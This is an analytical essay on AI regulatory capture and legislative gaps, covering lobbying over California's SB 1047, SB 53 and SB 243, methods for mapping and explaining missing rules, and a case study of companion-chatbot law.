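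Even without these complications, a price change would be hard to interpret, because investors react only to what they didn't expect. Let *π* be the probability they gave an election result beforehand, and *D* the loss in a company's value if it happens. When the result arrives, the price falls by (1 − *π*)*D*. A 2% fall means an expected loss of 4% if *π* was 0.5, but 10% if *π* was 0.8. Even if researchers could measure *D* exactly, they would learn what the company stood to lose from new rules, but not whether it had prevented any.

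### Two accounts of capture

Some economists argue that industry does not gain from regulatory silence. In 1971 George Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He argued that an industry wants subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitutes and barriers against new competitors, all of which need the state's help. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise to get them, while each of the many consumers who pay for them loses too little to resist. He cited the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

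Some AI lobbying fits this theory. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI called DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, "state-controlled" and recommended that the US government ban its models. OpenAI may have been sincerely worried about security, but a ban would also have removed a cheaper substitute for its products.

Stigler's theory is better at explaining why rules exist than why they are missing. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies make regulation weaker than intended by law or required by the public interest. The industry then benefits when legislators delete a duty or an agency doesn't enforce it.

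Carpenter and Moss also require more proof of capture than Stigler did. They argue that anyone who alleges it should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intentionally caused the shift. The last requirement excludes companies that benefit by luck, such as the start-up that profits from the lack of a hiring rule.

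The amendments to SB 1047 meet part of the standard for corrosive capture, since developers asked for changes and got some of them. People still dispute whether the changes harmed the public, because a narrower bill might also have been better. The evidence for corrosive capture in California is incomplete, but developers there put more effort into weakening SB 1047 than into using it to exclude competitors.

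California's 2018 privacy law, Dickinson's example of capture, fits Carpenter and Moss's account at least as well as Stigler's, because companies seem to have limited a rule more than they acquired one. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and Google, Facebook and other companies had paid for a campaign against it. Legislators then hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the initiative, using some language from industry lobbyists. The legislature could amend this statute much more easily than it could have amended the initiative.

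### Why a large company might want a rule

A company compares a proposed rule with what it expects to happen without it. Suppose a weak rule would cost a developer 5, and that without it there is a 30% chance of a strict rule costing 40. Silence then has an expected cost of 12, so the developer should support the weak rule. If the chance of a strict rule falls to 10%, the expected cost of silence falls to 4, and the developer should oppose both rules, even if its view of the dangers of AI hasn't changed.

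In 2023 Altman wanted licences for the most capable models, but in May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Strict federal rules had become much less likely by then, but he may also have changed his mind about whether licensing would work.

A company may support a duty it already fulfils, because the law then burdens only its rivals. Anthropic had published a safety framework before it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law made other large developers publish one too. That advantage would explain the endorsement, but so would a sincere belief in transparency. Anthropic had also written in 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and its chief executive had publicly opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws.

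Other companies prefer a rule that prevents several overlapping ones. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Companies may also accept a moderate rule to avoid a ban. Microsoft supported Washington State's 2020 law on government use of facial recognition, while the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium. The law's sponsor worked for Microsoft.

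A rule can also give developers legal protection that they would lack without one. Ball proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify the safety practices of developers who opt in. In return, people harmed by users' misuse could not sue certified developers in tort. A developer worried about unpredictable lawsuits might prefer this to having no rule. Victims would benefit only if certification prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits would.

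### Would central regulation protect the largest firms?

Dickinson argues that special rules for AI would turn public fears into "private moats" for the leading companies. Regulators often lack technical staff, and even experts in government may not know how companies use their systems. Regulators therefore consult the dominant firms, which can present their own habits as best practice. Smaller competitors that work differently then have to change their methods or leave the market.

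Fixed compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small firms. A study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the AI Act. The lower figure is 19% of annual revenue for a firm that earns €1 million, but about 0.02% for one that earns €1 billion.

European privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can help large firms. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites' use of suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%, and the market became 17% more concentrated, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the change disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising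 suppliers.

Ball adds that groups besides AI companies would lobby a central regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might all ask it to slow down products that compete with them, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Protecting lawyers this way would hurt clients who can't afford one. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, because a technical agency could hide them.

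But Ball also observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect it to secure their position. They may have judged that its direct costs exceeded any advantage over smaller rivals.

Legislators can also exempt small firms. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ball warns that thresholds based on models soon become outdated, and would rather regulate the leading companies as a whole. An inspection duty limited to those companies would cost a start-up nothing at first. But the leading developers would probably help write the standard, and a growing competitor would have to meet it once its revenue passed the threshold.

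## How to find a gap and establish its cause

A company can gain from a missing rule without having prevented it, so a researcher has to establish separately that the rule is missing and why. Reading the law is usually enough to show that the rule is missing, but finding out why requires records of what people proposed, wanted and feared.

### Crossing harms with rules

To find a gap, a researcher can draw a grid with specific harms or activities down the side and a jurisdiction's binding rules across the top. Each cell should record who has a duty, what it requires, when it takes effect and who can enforce it. The grid should include a column for general law, because otherwise hiring discrimination will look unregulated wherever no statute mentions hiring software. The law is silent on a harm or activity on a given date if its whole row is empty for that date.

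Broad categories can hide gaps. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares eight categories of AI risk with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. It scores each category by its best-matching subcategory, so one close match can make a whole category look covered. Even with this generous scoring, only frameworks written for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) covered them strongly.

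Researchers can start with AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that address AI directly and substantively. According to *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024), one person decides whether a document belongs in the archive. An annotator then reads it in full and decides which of 77 codes apply, such as bias, harm to health or a duty to evaluate a system. A second annotator reviews the result, and the two discuss any disagreements.

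Two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents to test how well they agreed. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 overall, where 1 is perfect, but it ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual codes. An apparent gap that depends on a code with lower agreement may just reflect a difference of opinion between annotators.

AGORA generally leaves out older general laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but would include guidance on how that act applies to AI. It also splits large bills into sections and records each one separately, so a single annual defence bill can add many documents on national security to the count.

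### Why a mention is not coverage

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, used a language model to sort AGORA's documents by risk and economic sector. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and applied it to more than 950. The test was small, and the group warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance.

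Human coders might not do much better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers with 13 language models and three doctoral students. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and models and students struggled with the same ambiguous texts. Clearer instructions reduced disagreement among the students and the better models. But coders can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all count any reference to "oversight" as coverage.

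*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the MIT classifications for 684 US federal documents dated between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It counts how many documents mention each of 24 risks and how many give it "good coverage", which means clearly described measures that usually take up at least a paragraph. The table lists some of the results.

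| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Failures of governance | 267 | 107 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interactions between several AI agents | 9 | 1 |

For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it well. Even a document with good coverage may not be binding, because the collection includes bills that never passed. Each document also counts equally, so a flood-forecasting law that discusses AI as a possible research subject counts as much as a major executive order. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measure attention. The tool in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. It scores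 how strongly a policy text emphasises aims such as national security or civil rights, but not whether the policy would work.

Hung and colleagues then compared attention with need. In an earlier survey, 272 experts had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. They converted each rating *v* to (*v* − 1)/4 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Finance has a rating of 5 for fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the difference is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Finance also had the largest overall mismatch of any sector.

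The gap may be less serious than it looks, because the difference would reach zero only if every document on fraud discussed finance, and banks have many duties under laws that never mention AI. The score is therefore best used to decide which sectors to investigate. The paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of fraud and weapons, so anyone who relies on the fraud figures should check the definitions.

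### What five regimes reach in agentic systems

A grid can also list the parts of an AI system instead of its harms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) scores how far regulation reaches eight parts of an agentic system. A score of 0 means no provision reaches the part, 1 means only indirect or voluntary provisions do, 2 means a general duty does, and 3 means a specific, enforceable duty does. The first two columns of figures below are averages of these scores.

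| Regime | Data, retrieval, model and output | Memory, agent, action and feedback | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| India's data protection law | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| NIST's AI framework and its generative AI profile | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| China's AI rules | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| US federal and state law | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only NIST's voluntary guidance scores above zero for the agent itself. Darapaneni and colleagues found no rule in any of the regimes on how a person delegates authority to an agent or how one agent hands a task to another.

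The scores are their own judgments, and some look inconsistent. NIST's guidance gets a 1 for mentioning agents, but China gets a 0 even though its AI safety framework mentions them too. American state law gets a 0 even though one provision allows electronic agents to form contracts. The book's overall averages also include a sixth regime, an international management standard, that is missing from its table of reasons. But raising both zeros to 1 wouldn't change the main result, that regulation covers data and models much more than agents. Neglect could easily explain this gap, because officials wrote most of these rules before agents were widely used.

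### Neighbours, drafts and meetings

After confirming a gap, a researcher can look for a similar jurisdiction that filled it. The two should face the same harm and have comparable staff and legal powers, but differ in how much the affected industry matters locally. The researcher should choose the comparison before looking at the outcomes, because anyone who searches fifty states will nearly always find one that acted first. States also copy one another's bills, so ten states with the same text are not ten independent observations.

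Successive drafts of a bill can show that legislators considered a duty and when they removed it, but seldom why, as was the case with SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. Lobbying records can narrow down the possible reasons. American federal lobbying reports list the client, the subjects, the amount spent and the bodies contacted, but not what the lobbyist asked for or which officials the lobbyist contacted. British ministers publish lists of their outside meetings, often with only a few words on the topic of each.

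These records can show that a company met with an official shortly before a change. To learn what they discussed, a researcher needs letters, emails or interviews. The US Congress is exempt from the federal freedom of information law, so researchers often can't get the most useful letters.

The order of events matters most. A deletion that follows a company's request is good evidence of influence if the sponsor's notes contain no other reason for it. If the deletion came first, either the sponsor anticipated an objection or the companies had nothing to do with it. A search for meetings can't establish which, because a sponsor can anticipate an objection without meeting anyone.

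### Public comments

When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can usually send a written comment. Some scholars worry that companies capture regulators by submitting comments with more technical information than anyone else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using responses to 40 AI-related requests for comment from 10 federal agencies. They removed duplicates, mass campaigns and comments under two pages, which cut the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

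Businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, so firms may leave legal argument to the associations that represent them.

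Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but the businesses did not. About 5% of the commenters produced 55% of all self-citations, and this group included civil society organisations and universities as well as companies. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators.

The careful wording is right, because a count of citations can't measure a comment's effect. A company may describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials may find that more useful than twenty articles. Tran and colleagues point out that many of the 40 requests have not led to a rule, so those requests had no outcome to test. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without a change to the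 binding text.

The bigger problem for research on regulatory silence is the study's choice of cases. Tran and colleagues kept only requests that led to some government response, such as a report. A harm that no agency asked about can't appear in such a sample, just as an issue that never reached the agenda couldn't appear in Dahl's. Tran and colleagues also removed the short comments, at least 8,327 of which came from individuals. Removing them makes sense in a study of evidence, but a researcher looking for suppressed grievances should start with them.

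### Scandals and elections

If an industry has kept a rule off the agenda, a scandal may weaken its influence long enough for the rule to pass. But a scandal also alerts officials who hadn't noticed the harm, so a new law soon afterwards fits both explanations. Checking whether the rule had been proposed before the scandal helps to distinguish them.

American drug law is a good example. Senator Estes Kefauver had investigated the drug industry since 1959 and wanted companies to prove that their medicines worked. In June 1962, Senate staff, administration officials and industry lawyers met without Kefauver and weakened the bill. A month later the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative that an American regulator had kept off the market, had caused severe birth defects abroad. The scandal made Kefauver's existing proposal much harder to oppose, and that October Congress passed a strong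 law that included his requirement.

If officials instead start drafting from scratch after a scandal, ignorance is the better explanation for their earlier silence, unless they kept quiet because they expected to lose. Interviews or old drafts might show whether they did. Elections are harder to interpret, because a new government may both depend less on an industry and hold different beliefs about regulation.

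### Surveys as evidence of what people would have done

Opinion surveys can help show whether people would have demanded a rule if nobody had exercised power, but not whether officials would have adopted it. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

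These majorities make it hard to argue that Americans are content with having no rules. They are much weaker evidence that people would have demanded a particular duty, such as outside inspection of internal systems. People give opinions even on subjects they know nothing about. In 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of respondents gave a view on the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. Agreeing with a rule in a survey also takes much less effort than spending a day at a hearing.

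An experiment could improve on this by giving half of the respondents a short, balanced description of internal deployment, then asking everyone to rank an inspection duty against other uses of public money. If only the informed group ranked it highly, lack of information would help explain the weak demand. The experiment could not show who, if anyone, was responsible for that lack.

Surveys can also estimate how many legislators have held back, even though few would admit it if asked directly. In a list experiment, one group receives three harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. A second group receives the same three plus a fourth, "I dropped a proposal because I feared an industry's reaction". If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 1.9, about 30% of legislators have dropped a proposal for that reason, and the survey has found this without any individual having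 to admit it. With 100 legislators in each group, however, the margin of error would be around 25 percentage points, and legislators rarely answer surveys.

### Weighing the findings

A researcher can combine such evidence by asking how likely each finding would be under each explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher starts with even odds (1 to 1) between power and neglect, then learns that legislators deleted a duty after private lobbying. The probability of this is, say, 0.4 if power explains the gap and 0.05 if neglect does, since staff sometimes drop a clause while tidying a bill. Dividing 0.4 by 0.05 gives 8, so the odds in favor of power rise to 8 to 1.

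Next, the researcher finds that similar places with less industry acted earlier. If this has probability 0.6 under power and 0.3 under neglect, it doubles the odds:

1 × (0.4 / 0.05) × (0.6 / 0.3) = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 correspond to a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent once one knows which explanation is true, but they might not be. For example, an advocacy group might have promoted the same bill in every state, which led small states to pass it early and brought lobbyists to the large one. Once the researcher knew about the lobbying, the early laws would be fairly likely under either explanation. If their probabilities became 0.7 under one explanation and 0.56 under the other, the second finding would multiply the odds by only 1.25, for a total of 10 to 1, or 91%. If the second finding added nothing, the odds would stay at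 8 to 1, or 89%.

Selective searching also weakens the evidence. Suppose the researcher checked ten places, each with a 30% chance of having acted earlier if neglect caused the gap, and reported only one that had. The chance of finding at least one such place is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, if neglect caused the gap, and almost 100% if power did. The finding therefore barely changes the odds of power against neglect.

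The result is even more sensitive to explanations that the researcher left out. Suppose a third possibility is that legislators sincerely came to believe the duty was a bad idea, and that each finding has probability 0.3 if so. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of power is

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.345

or about 70%. The evidence still counts strongly against neglect, but much less against conviction. More than one explanation can also be true at once, in which case the researcher should treat the combination as a separate possibility.

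Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely for a single law, but the calculation is useful because the researcher must state how surprising each finding would be if nobody had exercised power. Companies lobby on most bills that affect them, so a deletion after lobbying might be fairly likely even under neglect. If its probability under neglect were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the original ratio of 16 to 1 would fall to 4 to 1.

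### AI companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI programs that simulate a friend, partner or fictional character. The grid below compares American law before and after California's first law on them, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026.

| Harm or safeguard | General American law in 2024 | California under SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm | Families can sue after an injury | Operators need a published prevention protocol and must refer users to crisis services |
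| Sexual content for children | Criminal and consumer law cover some cases | Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent some explicit content for users they know are minors |
| Emotional dependence | Consumer law covers deceptive or unfair practices | Known minors get a reminder to take a break every three hours |
| Outside checks on the operator | No general duty | No duty |

The federal documents in AGORA would be a poor guide to duties that apply to AI companions. Hung and colleagues count both emotional dependence and trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency as overreliance, so the 24 documents they found to have good coverage of overreliance may contain few such duties.

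Warnings about companion chatbots appeared years before SB 243. In January 2023 the magazine *Vice* reported that users of Replika, a San Francisco companion app, had complained about unwanted sexual messages. The following month, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The authority could act quickly because it already had a general privacy law to enforce. The United States had no federal equivalent for adults or teenagers.

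Inadvertent inaction best describes the silence of American legislators in this first period. Companion chatbots were a small part of a new industry, and no well-known case exists of anyone blocking a bill on them. But staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, published a warning to companies in June 2024 about chatbots that offer companionship or romance. The FTC could sue over deceptive practices, but writing a new rule under its main consumer powers takes years. This suggests that the FTC's inaction was reluctant, though only internal records could confirm that anyone there had wanted a rule.

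The issue became much more prominent in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with its chatbots. More families sued in December. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, so existing law could apply to the injury. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and none of the general laws Garcia relied on specified in advance what an operator should do when a child mentioned suicide.

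State legislators responded quickly. California State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. In May, New York adopted a shorter law as part of its budget. It requires regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. There is no sign that either state had shelved a proposal like Kefauver's, which supports the view that the earlier silence came mostly from inattention. Congress passed no comparable law in 2025, and the public record does not show which type of inaction this was.

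In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Later that month, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The inquiry imposed no new safety duties. If the FTC lacked evidence, "calculated inaction" is a fair description, since it was at least gathering some.

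By then California's legislators were close to passing two bills. One of them, SB 243, originally required regular outside audits and required operators to prevent features that reward users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill in September. Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, counted at least $2.5 million in lobbying by technology companies and their associations in the first half of the session. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, withdrew its support for the weakened bill.

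Imposed inaction is a plausible description of these deletions, but the evidence is weaker than in the invented example. The lobbying total covers more than one bill and does not show who asked for which change. New York's law has no audits either, though the state has far fewer chatbot companies and acted earlier on suicide prevention. California also dropped audits from SB 53 in the same session. The two deletions may share a cause, such as the cost of audits, a shortage of auditors or concern about what Newsom would sign, so they should not count as two independent signs of industry power. Whatever the cause, legislators chose to remove audits that were already in the bills.

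On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage things such as self-harm or sexual conversations. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban for minors, and promised to work on another bill in 2026. The objection is reasonable, because no developer can guarantee that a determined teenager will never get a harmful answer. Technology companies had also campaigned against AB 1064, so Newsom may have had two reasons for the veto, each sufficient on its own.

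Newsom's stated reason fits calculated inaction. To argue that companies imposed the veto, a researcher would need evidence that he would otherwise have signed. The letters and staff advice on AB 1064 would be the best place to look, especially for any sign that his staff raised the concern about a ban before the companies did.
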